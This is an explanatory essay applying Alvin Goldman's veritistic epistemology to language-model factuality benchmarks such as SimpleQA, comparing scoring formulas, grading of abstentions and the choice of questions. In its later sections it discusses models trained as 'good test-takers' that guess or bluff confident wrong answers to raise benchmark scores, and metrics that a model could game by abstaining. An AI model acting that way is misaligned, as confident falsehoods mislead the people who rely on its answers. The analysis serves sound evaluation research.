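# Factuality benchmarks as measures of veritistic value

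## Veritism and how a factuality benchmark works

Veritism is a position in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. A veritist judges an information practice, such as a newspaper's editing rules, a court's rules of evidence or the habit of asking a friend, by how well it produces true beliefs and prevents error and ignorance. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (1938–2024) developed the position in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999).

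Factuality benchmarks came later than veritism and from a different field. A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts with a procedure for grading how true a language model's answers are. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and customers can use them to choose one.

### Goldman's framework

Epistemologists have traditionally studied the lone inquirer, although most of what people believe comes directly or indirectly from what others say and write. In *Social Epistemology* (1999), Goldman asked for a branch of epistemology that would also evaluate social practices. He defined a social practice very loosely, as any type of event sequence that involves two or more agents and helps produce beliefs, so both lying and peer review count. In *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000), he included communication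 technologies among the things to assess, alongside speakers, hearers and editors.

Goldman judged practices by truth, which sets him apart from two groups of rivals. Some theorists would judge practices by how well they produce agreement. Goldman replied that a consensus that the earth is flat is no great intellectual achievement. Social constructionists deny that there are facts apart from what a community accepts. Goldman assumed that a proposition is normally true or false whether or not anyone believes it, and he thought this held even when the categories are human inventions. For example, people invented the days of the week, but it can still be true that a speaker gave a talk on Tuesday and false that the talk was on Monday.

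"Knowledge" in this framework means only true belief. Many philosophers would also ask whether the believer had good reasons. Goldman regarded justified belief as often a means to true belief, but his measures leave justification out. He also did not think that truth outranks everything else. Fallis, in *Epistemic Value Theory and Information Ethics*, gives the example of a disaffected teenager who learns how to make a bomb. This outcome is epistemically better than the teenager staying ignorant, but worse all things considered.

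In the veritistic framework, belief states have fundamental value or disvalue. Knowledge is good in itself, from the intellectual point of view, and error is bad. Practices have only instrumental value, which they get from the belief states they cause. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, describes how to evaluate a practice. A person becomes interested in a question, applies the practice to answer it, and later holds a belief that may be better or worse than the first. The practice gets a credit if the value of the belief has gone up and a debit if it has gone down.

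The phrase "a question begins to interest somebody" means that a belief has veritistic value only as a response to a question that interests the believer. Memorising the serial numbers on banknotes that nobody will ever ask about does not make a person better informed in Goldman's sense. Fallis (2006), in *Epistemic Value Theory and Social Epistemology*, wanted to go further and weight each true belief by how interested people are in its topic.

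Goldman offered two ways of assigning numbers to belief states. The simpler one, the three-state scheme, fits the ordinary idea that a person either believes a proposition, rejects it or has no opinion. For a yes-or-no question, a true belief has value 1, withheld judgment 0.5 and a false belief 0. Goldman (2009) later presented this ranking as the standard view among epistemologists. The even spacing is more contentious, because it makes the gain from moving from no opinion to a true belief equal to the loss from moving from no opinion to a false one. Fallis takes Goldman to be implicitly giving equal weight to having true beliefs and avoiding error, a weighting philosophers have disagreed about for centuries.

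The second measure, and Goldman's main proposal, allows for degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Its rule is short:

V-value of a belief of strength X in the true answer = X

V-value is Goldman's term for how good a belief state is as an answer to a question. In Olsson's example, Mary wonders whether it will rain tomorrow and believes to degree 0.8 that it will. If it rains, her belief state has a V-value of 0.8. If it stays dry, the V-value is 0.2, her degree of belief in the true answer, "no rain" (assuming that her two degrees of belief add up to 1). A person whose degree of belief in a proposition rises from 0.40 to 0.80 therefore gains 0.40 in V-value if the proposition is true and loses 0.40 if it is false.

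Full belief in the truth scores 1, an even split scores 0.5 and full belief in the falsehood scores 0, so the two measures agree wherever both apply. The score changes linearly between those points, which has an awkward consequence for anyone who reports a degree of belief in order to score well but makes it easy to describe how close a person is to the truth.

Most practices affect more than one person. Goldman's example is a community of four people who are interested in whether p, which is in fact true, is true or false. Each begins with some degree of belief in p and has a different degree of belief after they apply a practice.

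| Person | Belief in p before | Belief in p after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| S2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| S3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| S4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.20 |

The group's V-value, which is the mean of its members' V-values, rises from 0.55 to 0.75. The practice therefore gets a credit of 0.20 in this application, even though S3, who started closest to the truth, ends up furthest from it.

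Fallis shows that the choice to take the mean can affect which policy ranks higher. Suppose that under one policy three people have 5 units of knowledge each, and under another they have 3, 10 and 3. The second policy has the higher mean, 5.33 against 5, but someone who gave priority to the worst informed would prefer the first. Goldman made an exception for cases such as a ship's crew, where it matters more that particular people know particular things than that the average is high. Fallis also points out that the mean counts two people learning the same fact as twice as good as one person learning it, which seems wrong when the alternative is that somebody discovers something new.

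One application is weak evidence about a practice. The four people might have been lucky, or have started from unusual opinions. Goldman therefore wanted to know how a practice would perform across a wide range of possible applications, and he was wary even of real track records because they may partly reflect chance. Olsson describes the result as averaging twice. The evaluator first works out the mean effect on the people involved in each application, giving E₁, E₂ and so on up to Eₙ, and then averages those means to get the practice's V-value, (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)/n. This definition assumes that p has a truth-value, but not that the evaluator knows it. Goldman acknowledged the difficulty of calculating the V-value without that knowledge.

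For at least one practice there is a proof that it does well on average. Goldman and Moshe Shaked considered a person who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They showed that such a person can expect to move towards the truth, provided that he or she has the right figures for how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. (The two figures must differ, and the person must not start out certain.)

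For example, a patient whose degree of belief that he has a disease is 0.50 takes a test that comes out positive for 80 per cent of people who have it and 20 per cent of people who do not. His belief rises to 0.80 after a positive result and falls to 0.20 after a negative one. If he is ill, his expected degree of belief in the truth after the test is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68, up from 0.50. If he is healthy, his expected belief that he is healthy rises by the same amount, so taking the test is a good practice even though it will mislead him one time in five.

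The proof also applies to testimony, where the evidence is what somebody says. Goldman conceded that the condition is hard to meet. A hearer would have to know how likely the speaker is to say such a thing when it is true, and how likely when it is false. Nobody has kept such figures for most human speakers, but developers and outside testers keep something like them for language models.

### One question through a benchmark

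In October 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. An example question in the announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the men's 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst.

According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a worker whom OpenAI calls an AI trainer writes each question and its answer, and links to a web page that supports the answer. The question must have a single answer that does not change over time. A trainer may not just ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct. The trainer has to ask which city or which company. In the football question, the words "open play" exclude penalties so that only one answer is correct.

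The trainer then looks at four responses from OpenAI's models and discards the question unless at least one is wrong, which keeps the set difficult. A second trainer answers the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. If the two answers differ, OpenAI drops the question. If they match, the answer becomes the reference answer and is treated as the truth, although strictly it is what two people found on the web.

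Next the evaluator puts the question to the model under test. OpenAI did this without letting the model browse, so the response had to come from what the model had absorbed in training. The model gets no list of options and writes its response in ordinary prose. Some evaluators also add an instruction. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has a benchmark of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that each model is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

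The research group Epoch AI instead encourages models to guess. It runs *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which cuts OpenAI's question set to 1,000 questions after removing duplicates and faulty answers. The prompt on Epoch AI's page for the benchmark describes a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong and asks for a single best guess. An unsure model might well abstain under the first instruction and name a player under the second.

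The response then goes to the grader. In nearly all recent benchmarks of this kind the grader is itself a language model. OpenAI used a version of ChatGPT, which receives the question, the reference answer and the response, along with written instructions and sample gradings, and returns one letter for one of three verdicts. These are OpenAI's own examples for the football question, two of them in paraphrase:

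| Response | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Correct | Gives the reference answer in full |
| "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" | Correct | The extra detail contradicts nothing |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer |
| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | Incorrect | The first name contradicts it |
| Weghorst, plus an unsure guess that van Dijk scored too | Incorrect | A hedged contradiction still counts |
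| "I don't know the answer to that question" | Not attempted | Neither gives the answer nor contradicts it |
| Advice to look the scorer up online | Not attempted | As above |

A response counts as "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively, and "not attempted" otherwise.

The boundaries between grades can be fine. One sample question in the grader's instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The grader should mark "Malia" alone as "incorrect", but should mark a response "not attempted" if it names Malia as one of two children and admits to being unsure about the other.

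Other benchmarks grade responses differently. A response that lists three possible pairs of names without settling on any is "incorrect" under OpenAI's instructions but "not attempted" under the revised instructions that Haas and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA Verified. Jackson and colleagues add a fourth verdict, "partially correct", for responses that are accurate but not detailed enough. One of their questions asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

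A language model used as a grader can also make mistakes. Wei and colleagues did not formally study their grader's errors, but they read 100 responses under each of its three verdicts and disagreed with it on two of the 300.

A hallucination, as the term is used here, is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. OpenAI's announcement also applies the word to answers that evidence does not support. The verdict "incorrect" is broader than hallucination in the sense used here, since it includes the guess about van Dijk, which was wrong but hesitant.

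An abstention is a response that gives no answer, such as "I don't know". Graders label abstentions "not attempted", along with some partial answers like the one about Malia.

After repeating the procedure for every question, the evaluator counts the verdicts. When Wei and colleagues tested models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2 per cent of the questions right and 60.8 per cent wrong, and left 1.0 per cent unattempted. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 per cent right and 36.1 per cent wrong, and left 35.0 per cent unattempted.

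GPT-4o has the higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, which counts an abstention as a failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher on correct given attempted, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It scores 44.5 per cent on this measure, while GPT-4o's score stays close to its accuracy because it attempted nearly every question. The counts alone are not enough to determine which model did better, because that depends on how bad a wrong answer is and how much an abstention is worth. Benchmarks use different formulas to combine the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

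Goldman's framework is relevant to that choice because the three verdicts parallel his three belief states, so any formula for combining them assigns relative values to truth, error and ignorance. People also now commonly use language models to settle questions, which is the sort of practice he wanted to evaluate. However, veritistic value depends on what people believe, and the benchmark grades only what a model writes.

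## The case for reading benchmark scores as veritistic value

It takes several steps to get from a set of graded answers to a conclusion about people's beliefs. Written out as an argument, the steps are:

1. Answering people's questions with a language model is an information practice.
2. The veritistic value of an information practice lies in the true beliefs it produces and the error and ignorance it prevents.
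3. A correct answer in a benchmark stands in for a true belief in the user, a wrong answer for a false belief, and an abstention for ignorance.
4. The benchmark's questions stand in for the questions that interest the people who use the model.
5. So a total of the verdicts, with a suitable value attached to each, estimates the model's veritistic value.

Premises 1 and 2 are matters of definition. Goldman's social practices involve two or more agents, but he also wanted to assess communication technologies, so his framework can plausibly cover a person alone with a chatbot. Other philosophers have applied his standards to several such technologies. Thagard (1997), in *Internet Epistemology*, assessed e-mail, preprint archives and the World Wide Web as aids to scientific research. Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, asked whether people were likely to acquire knowledge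 from having access to Wikipedia, and concluded that they were. A language model is like an encyclopaedia in that many people wrote the text behind it and many more consult it.

Premise 2 is veritism itself. A critic who thinks a true belief is worth little without good reasons to support it will reject the premise, and no experiment on chatbots would settle the disagreement.

The assumption that answers stand in for beliefs (premise 3) is empirical. Whether it holds depends mainly on uptake, the extent to which a user's belief moves towards the model's answer. A user who distrusts the model may stay ignorant after a correct answer, and a user who knows that an answer is wrong may ignore it. When the model abstains, users keep their prior beliefs, so they aren't necessarily ignorant, and they may look elsewhere for an answer.

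Whether the benchmark's questions resemble the ones people care about (premise 4) is also an empirical matter. The test is Goldman's condition that a question must interest the believer. A model could do well on questions about football scorers and badly on questions about drug doses, and its score on the football questions would then be a poor guide to its value for a nurse.

The conclusion also depends on the values attached to the verdicts. Setting the error penalty, the number of points lost for a wrong answer, requires a judgement about how bad error is, and no definition or experiment can supply that judgement.

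Even if every premise holds, the total corresponds to the beliefs people end up with, whereas Goldman's quantity is the change in their beliefs. This matters little for comparisons. If the same people ask two models the same questions, they start with the same beliefs, so the difference between the totals is the difference in veritistic value. But one model's total alone does not show whether people gained anything by asking. Fallis raises a similar issue about Wikipedia. Following Bertrand Meyer, he argues that the relevant comparison may be with the free websites people would read from their search results if Wikipedia did not exist, rather than with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

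### The score formulas

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and n the number of questions not attempted. Accuracy is c/(c + i + n), and correct given attempted is c/(c + i).

Wei and colleagues say that accuracy is roughly like recall, the share of relevant documents that a search engine finds, and that correct given attempted is roughly like precision, the share of the documents found that are relevant. People who work on search often combine recall and precision into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is a kind of average that stays closer to the lower number. Wei and colleagues do the same for SimpleQA, where the F-score is 2c/(2c + 2i + n). A model that attempts every question and gets 30 per cent right has an F-score of 30 per cent. A model that is right on 80 per cent of its attempts needs an accuracy of only about 18.5 per cent to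 match it. Haas and colleagues also use the F-score for their headline results on SimpleQA Verified.

The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, or (c − i)/(c + i + n). Jackson and colleagues multiply it by 100 and call it the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 for a model that gets everything wrong to 100 for one that gets everything right. A model that abstains on every question scores 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

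Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct. Without their extra category of partially correct answers, this is i/(i + n). It estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Despite the name, a model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had a rate of only 26 per cent, but its accuracy was 16 per cent. It therefore answered about 22 per cent of all questions wrongly (26 per cent of the remaining 84 per cent). The rate also includes wrong answers that the model hedged.

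Some of these formulas could not measure veritistic value, even in principle. Goldman gives each belief a value and then takes averages, so the value of one person's belief about one question does not depend on beliefs about other questions. Accuracy and the net score work the same way. Accuracy gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the net score gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a withheld answer.

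The other formulas are ratios whose denominators change with the model's behaviour. A model can score 100 per cent on "correct given attempted" by answering one easy question correctly and abstaining from the rest, and it can get a hallucination rate of zero by never answering.

The F-score is harder to game, but how much it rewards a guess depends on how well the model is already doing. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing always raises the expected F-score if the model is more than 50 per cent sure. Their formula implies that a guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, because turning an abstention into an attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if the attempt succeeds, 2 to the numerator. A model with an F-score of 0.30 gains on average from any guess with more than a 15 per cent chance of success, while a model with an F-score of 0.80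 needs more than 40 per cent. It is hard to see why an answer with a 20 per cent chance of being right should be worth giving to the users of one model but not to the users of the other.

### Power and reliability

Goldman had terms for the contrast between accuracy and "correct given attempted" long before language models existed. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), he evaluated the mental processes by which people form beliefs on more than their reliability. Hatfield's commentary on Goldman's project, *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability* (1986), notes that Goldman included power and speed among the virtues of individuals. For social practices, he listed reliability, power, fecundity, speed and efficiency.

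The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a reliable process as one that produces a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. Questions on which a person forms no belief don't affect this ratio. Thagard, who takes his standards from Goldman, measures the power of a practice by its ability to help people find true answers to the questions that interest them. Someone who forms very few beliefs, all of them true, is perfectly reliable but has little power.

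In *Foundations of social epistemics*, Goldman held that the standards for judging social procedures, including reliability and power, would be much the same as those for judging individuals. On a benchmark, correct given attempted corresponds to reliability, since it is the proportion of truths among the answers given. Accuracy corresponds to power, since every question the model fails to answer correctly lowers it, whatever the reason. The arithmetic matches exactly, but the comparison is meaningful only if premises 3 and 4 hold, because Goldman was talking about beliefs and about questions that interest somebody.

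Hatfield doubted that a basic mental process produces any fixed proportion of truths. One of his examples is the tendency to search memory for information that fits with a new belief. This search will tend to lead to more truths if the beliefs already stored are mostly true, and to more errors if they are mostly false. Similarly, a model's score on correct given attempted depends on both the model and the questions. SimpleQA is designed to be difficult, so a model that scores 45 per cent on it could give a much higher proportion of true answers in ordinary use.

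One source can have more power but less reliability than another. In Fallis's example, somebody buying an encyclopaedia might care more about its power, which is how much accurate information it contains, or about its reliability, which is how much of its information is accurate. A comparison by the journal *Nature* had found Wikipedia's science articles only slightly less reliable than Britannica's, and Wikipedia was several times larger. Fallis thought that Wikipedia's power, speed and reach could well make up for the difference in many circumstances. Somebody reading out of curiosity may not mind a few errors, but a person choosing a medical treatment wants to be sure that the information is right.

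Factuality benchmarks have less to do with the rest of Goldman's list. The scores don't measure fecundity, the number of people who acquire the knowledge. Jackson and colleagues do publish the cost of running each model on their questions, which is relevant to efficiency.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

In the announcement of their work on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a smaller reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, got 22 per cent of the questions right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. These are the results under each formula, with Goldman's three-state scheme added:

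| Score | Formula | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c/(c + i + n) | 22% | 24% | o4-mini |
| Correct given attempted | c/(c + i) | 46% | 24% | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| F-score | 2c/(2c + 2i + n) | 0.30 | 0.24 | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| Net score (× 100) | (c − i)/(c + i + n) | −4 | −51 | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | i/(i + n) | 33% | 99% | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
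| Three-state scheme | (c + 0.5n)/(c + i + n) | 0.48 | 0.245 | GPT-5-thinking-mini |

The same answers put o4-mini ahead on accuracy and behind on everything else. In Goldman's older terms, o4-mini has slightly more power and far less reliability. (Kalai and colleagues use "rate of hallucination" for the share of all questions answered wrongly, so their figures are 26 and 75 per cent, where the formula in the table gives 33 and 99.)

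If 100 people with no prior opinion each ask a model one of these questions and believe any answer they get, switching from GPT-5-thinking-mini to o4-mini reduces the number left without an answer from 52 to 1. The number with a true belief rises by 2, and the number with a false belief rises by 49. This is an improvement in accuracy because that measure gives ignorance and error the same value. Any error penalty above about 0.04 of a point would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

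The three-state scheme scores GPT-5-thinking-mini at 0.48, which is 0.22 for its correct answers plus half of 0.52 for its abstentions. This score is the net score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the two always rank models in the same order. The model's net score of −0.04 becomes (1 − 0.04)/2, or 0.48.

On this scale, the 100 people scored 0.50 before they asked anything, because none of them had an opinion. Asking GPT-5-thinking-mini leaves them slightly worse off, and asking o4-mini leaves them much worse off. The result does not show that either model misinforms people on the whole, because OpenAI chose the questions for their difficulty.

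Goldman stated his scheme for yes-or-no questions, but the answers in SimpleQA are names, dates and numbers. Someone with no idea of a stranger's birthday has a degree of belief of roughly 1/365 in the true date. On Goldman's main measure, the V-value of that state is about 0.003, compared with 0.5 for ignorance on a yes-or-no question, so being ignorant of the birthday is hardly better than being wrong about it. If ignorance has almost no value, the total is close to accuracy, and o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini. That order reverses only if the people who get no answer already give the true answer a probability of at least about 4 per cent on average.

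Goldman's two measures can therefore rank these models differently, even though they agree on yes-or-no questions. A defender of accuracy can reasonably argue from V-value that when there are hundreds of possible answers, a person who abstains is almost as far from the truth as one who is mistaken. But most people would probably think it is worse to be sure of the wrong birthday than to know that one doesn't know it. The three-state scheme fits that judgement better, and Kalai and colleagues likewise write that errors are worse than abstentions.

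### Knowledge in the model or effects on people

The most serious objection is that factuality benchmarks measure what a model knows, and their designers never meant them to measure effects on people. Haas and colleagues present SimpleQA Verified as a test of parametric knowledge, the information stored in a model's parameters during training. Wei and colleagues describe SimpleQA as a test of whether models "know what they know". Similarly, a written driving test measures how well a candidate knows the rules of the road, and it can do that well without measuring how many accidents the candidate later has.

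The two readings of a score differ most clearly over lucky guesses. If a model picks a date at random and happens to be right, the point it earns is noise to someone measuring knowledge. But a user who believes the date still has a true belief, and true belief is all that Goldman's measures count.

Benchmarks may not measure knowledge, however. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) found that language model researchers use the word "knowledge" rather loosely. Many take a model to know a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model may put Berlin in that gap and Hamburg in a differently worded sentence about the same fact. The paper sets out five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, most of which require more than a correct response. One requires the model to also accept whatever follows from the fact, and another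 requires a justification. In the paper's survey of about 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions.

A single correct answer on SimpleQA is weak evidence of knowledge under any of the stricter definitions. This does not defeat the objection, because a benchmark can measure something narrower, such as the ability to recall facts when asked, and still have nothing to do with users.

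The treatment of abstentions is a bigger problem for the knowledge reading. If the aim were only to find out which facts a model has stored, a wrong answer and an abstention would both indicate a missing fact, and accuracy would be the only score needed. The designers could reply that they are also testing a second kind of knowledge, the model's awareness of its own limits. That would justify reporting wrong answers and abstentions separately, but it wouldn't settle how many correct answers should offset a wrong one.

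People tend to settle that exchange rate by appealing to how models are used. Jackson and colleagues defend their net score by arguing that it corresponds to a model's expected usefulness in practice. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the statistical ideal might be to score a model in an evaluation the way one would want to score it in its intended application.

The main reply to the objection is that scores have consequences whatever the designers intended, because buyers use them to choose models. Jackson and colleagues recommend their benchmark for this purpose, and advise people who need factual knowledge to choose a model by its results in their own field rather than by its general ability. Someone who follows this advice is treating the score as a forecast of what will happen when people ask the model questions, and that forecast is reliable only to the extent that premises 3 and 4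 hold.

Developers also use scores to decide what to build. Wei and colleagues hoped that releasing SimpleQA would encourage the field to train more trustworthy models. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks have had the opposite effect, because developers optimise their models to be good test-takers, and good test-takers guess. Of ten popular evaluations they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Their argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any particular developer trained a model to bluff, but the incentive is clear from o4-mini, which beat its successor on accuracy by guessing.

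The link between scoring and training can be more direct. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's responses during training and adjust the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely, so the scoring formula partly determines how the model behaves. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method, TruthRL, in which the reward includes a fixed penalty for errors. It then presents a method in which the penalty varies with a confidence target, the level of confidence a model should have before it answers. This method produces a single model that answers more or less readily as the target changes.

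The reply is only that people already rely on benchmark scores as if they were good estimates of veritistic value, which doesn't show that they are. It therefore matters how far premises 3 and 4 are true and whether the weights are sensible. A developer choosing between OpenAI's two models on accuracy alone would release o4-mini, and people who asked it questions like SimpleQA's would get a wrong answer three times out of four.

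## Which questions are asked and who settles the answers

A question set assigns values to truths, whether or not its designers intend this. If every correct answer earns one point, a topic's weight in the score is its share of the questions. OpenAI used ChatGPT to sort SimpleQA's 4,326 questions by topic, and Wei and colleagues report 858 on science and technology, 709 on politics and 550 on art. Science and technology therefore accounts for about 20 per cent of the available points, and art for about 13 per cent.

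Some topics get their weight in a benchmark by accident. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions in SimpleQA about when municipalities in Colombia were founded, and they suspect that badly designed incentives for the question writers caused this. A writer who has produced one such question can quickly produce many more. Those 119 questions account for 2.75 percentage points of accuracy, more than the two points separating o4-mini from GPT-5-thinking-mini.

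### How designers choose questions

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, is about common misconceptions. One of its questions is what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. Its standard of truth is strict and literal, so a superstition counts as false however many people believe it. The largest models of the time generally did worst, apparently because they had learned more of people's false beliefs.

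TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. By 2025 models did so well on it that Haas and colleagues thought it could no longer be used to distinguish the best ones. It also has a multiple-choice version, and Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) point out in *KoSimpleQA* that a model can do well on multiple-choice questions by guessing or eliminating unlikely options.

SimpleQA avoids that shortcut because the model has to produce the answer itself. Its rules about permanence and difficulty lead the question writers to obscure facts. If a fact is settled for good and GPT-4 still gets it wrong, there is a fair chance that few people have written about it. One question asks for the date Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. About a third of the answers are dates, and another quarter are people's names.

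Haas and colleagues made SimpleQA Verified by cutting this set down in stages. At each stage, they tracked how one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored on the remaining questions.

| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Start with SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Allow one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0 |
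| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models get right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Some of these steps have nothing to do with which truths matter. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions (fourth row) because the source pages belong to publishers who restrict how AI companies may use their content. They removed another 73 (last row) for being too easy, because cleaning up the set had raised scores and they wanted to leave developers room to improve.

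Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis instead chose the six domains of AA-Omniscience, which cover 42 topics, partly because they account for 44 per cent of US wages. They also looked for fields where people increasingly use language models and where factual precision matters. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions from published sources, then revises or discards the vague ones. For instance, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answer.

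Wages are a reasonable guide to which questions matter at work, but they don't reflect what people want to know outside work, because someone helping a child with homework or settling an argument about a film isn't paid for getting the facts right.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, chose questions for their importance to the public. Some are simple factual queries, and others concern contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report on Full Fact's 2026 benchmark, the charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the responses to 22 of the questions.

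### Interest and trivial truths

Goldman gave examples of questions whose answers he thought had no value. Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, lists three of them: what the 323rd entry in the Wichita, Kansas, phone directory is, who came sixth in the women's breaststroke at the 1976 Olympics, and what Domenico Scarlatti's maternal grandmother was called. These questions would fit well in SimpleQA, which includes a question about the name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985.

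Under Goldman's condition, such answers can still have value for some people. A biographer of Scarlatti may badly want to know the grandmother's name, and a true belief about it would then have its full value. Anyone who types a question into a chatbot presumably has some interest in the answer. But paid workers or automated agents make up the benchmark questions, so there may be nobody who wants to know the answers.

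Philosophers disagree about whether uninteresting truths have any value. Ernest Sosa gives the example of a person at the beach who counts the grains in a handful of sand. Michael Lynch holds that every true belief is worth having, other things being equal, although people usually have better things to do than acquire trivial ones. William Alston, like Goldman, limits the value to truths about interesting or important topics. Philip Kitcher similarly holds that science aims at significant truth rather than truth of any kind. Even if Lynch is right, it doesn't follow that all truths are equally valuable, but a benchmark that gives each one point treats them as if they were.

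Grimm raises a difficulty for Goldman's side. Suppose somebody idly and carelessly counts the specks of dust on a desk and concludes there are eighteen. This belief is badly formed, even if it is true. But if beliefs are good or bad only because of how well they serve valuable truths, and truths about dust have no value, then nothing seems to make this belief bad.

Sosa's solution is to judge a performance separately from the value of its goal. Someone who has come to hate guns can still recognise a good shot. Similarly, people can judge how well a belief achieves truth without deciding whether that truth is worth having. Grimm thinks this is not enough, because calling a belief unjustified implies that the person who holds it really ought to reconsider it, whereas a bad move in a card game matters only to those who care about winning.

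Sosa's approach suits designers who say they are only testing what a model knows. Grimm's objection is weak here, because nobody needs to reproach a model for its beliefs to measure its recall. But the approach doesn't help anyone who wants to know how much good a model does its users.

Trivial truths might simply contain less truth than important ones, in which case we could leave interest out altogether. Treanor (2012) raises roughly this possibility in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, replying to a popular argument that inquiry must aim at something besides truth. The argument compares a truth about the distance between two grains of sand with a truth about how stars form from clouds of hydrogen. Any inquirer would rather learn about the stars, so on this argument inquirers must want importance as well as truth.

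Treanor replies that the argument works only if the two sentences contain the same amount of truth, and that nobody has given a reason to think they do. "Affan has a daughter and a son" plainly contains more truth than "Affan has a daughter". The sentence about stars also contains several truths, including that stars form, that they form from molecular hydrogen and that the hydrogen collapses under gravity. The inquirer who prefers it may just prefer more truth to less. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by counting swigs from the bottle.

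Benchmarks make each answer worth one point, however much it contains. Treanor's argument therefore gives a reason to distrust equal weights that does not depend on what anybody finds interesting. It doesn't supply better weights, because he offers no unit for measuring truth in this paper. He also sets aside Goldman's separate claim, about the phone directory, that some truths are not worth knowing at all.

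### What people ask chatbots

If the value of an answer depends on interest, a natural remedy is to take questions from real users. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *FactBench*, starting from a public collection of a million conversations with language models. They took the first message of each English conversation and removed repeats, which left 294,333 prompts.

A clustering program then grouped prompts on similar subjects into 382 clusters. It could not place 142,702 prompts (48.5 per cent), and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues dropped these as too specific. A language model classified 45.8 per cent of the remaining prompts as needing an answer that could be checked with a web search. Two language models scored these roughly 70,000 prompts for usefulness, which meant being clear, relevant to many people, interesting to a broad audience and within a model's abilities. About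 4,200 scored high enough, and the researchers kept the 1,000 that had drawn the most false or uncheckable statements from models.

These figures suggest that checkable questions make up a little under half of what people ask, at least among the prompts that fit a cluster. Factuality benchmarks don't measure how well a model handles the rest. The conversations date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and people may well use chatbots differently now.

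The excluded prompts are a problem for anyone using FactBench to estimate veritistic value. On Goldman's account, a question needs to interest only one believer, so a very specific request counts as much as a popular one. Fallis's weighting by interest might justify giving a niche request less weight, but it would hardly justify giving no weight to nearly half of everything people asked. The final set contains about one in 294 of the original prompts. Real people wrote them all, but they are no longer a fair sample of what people ask.

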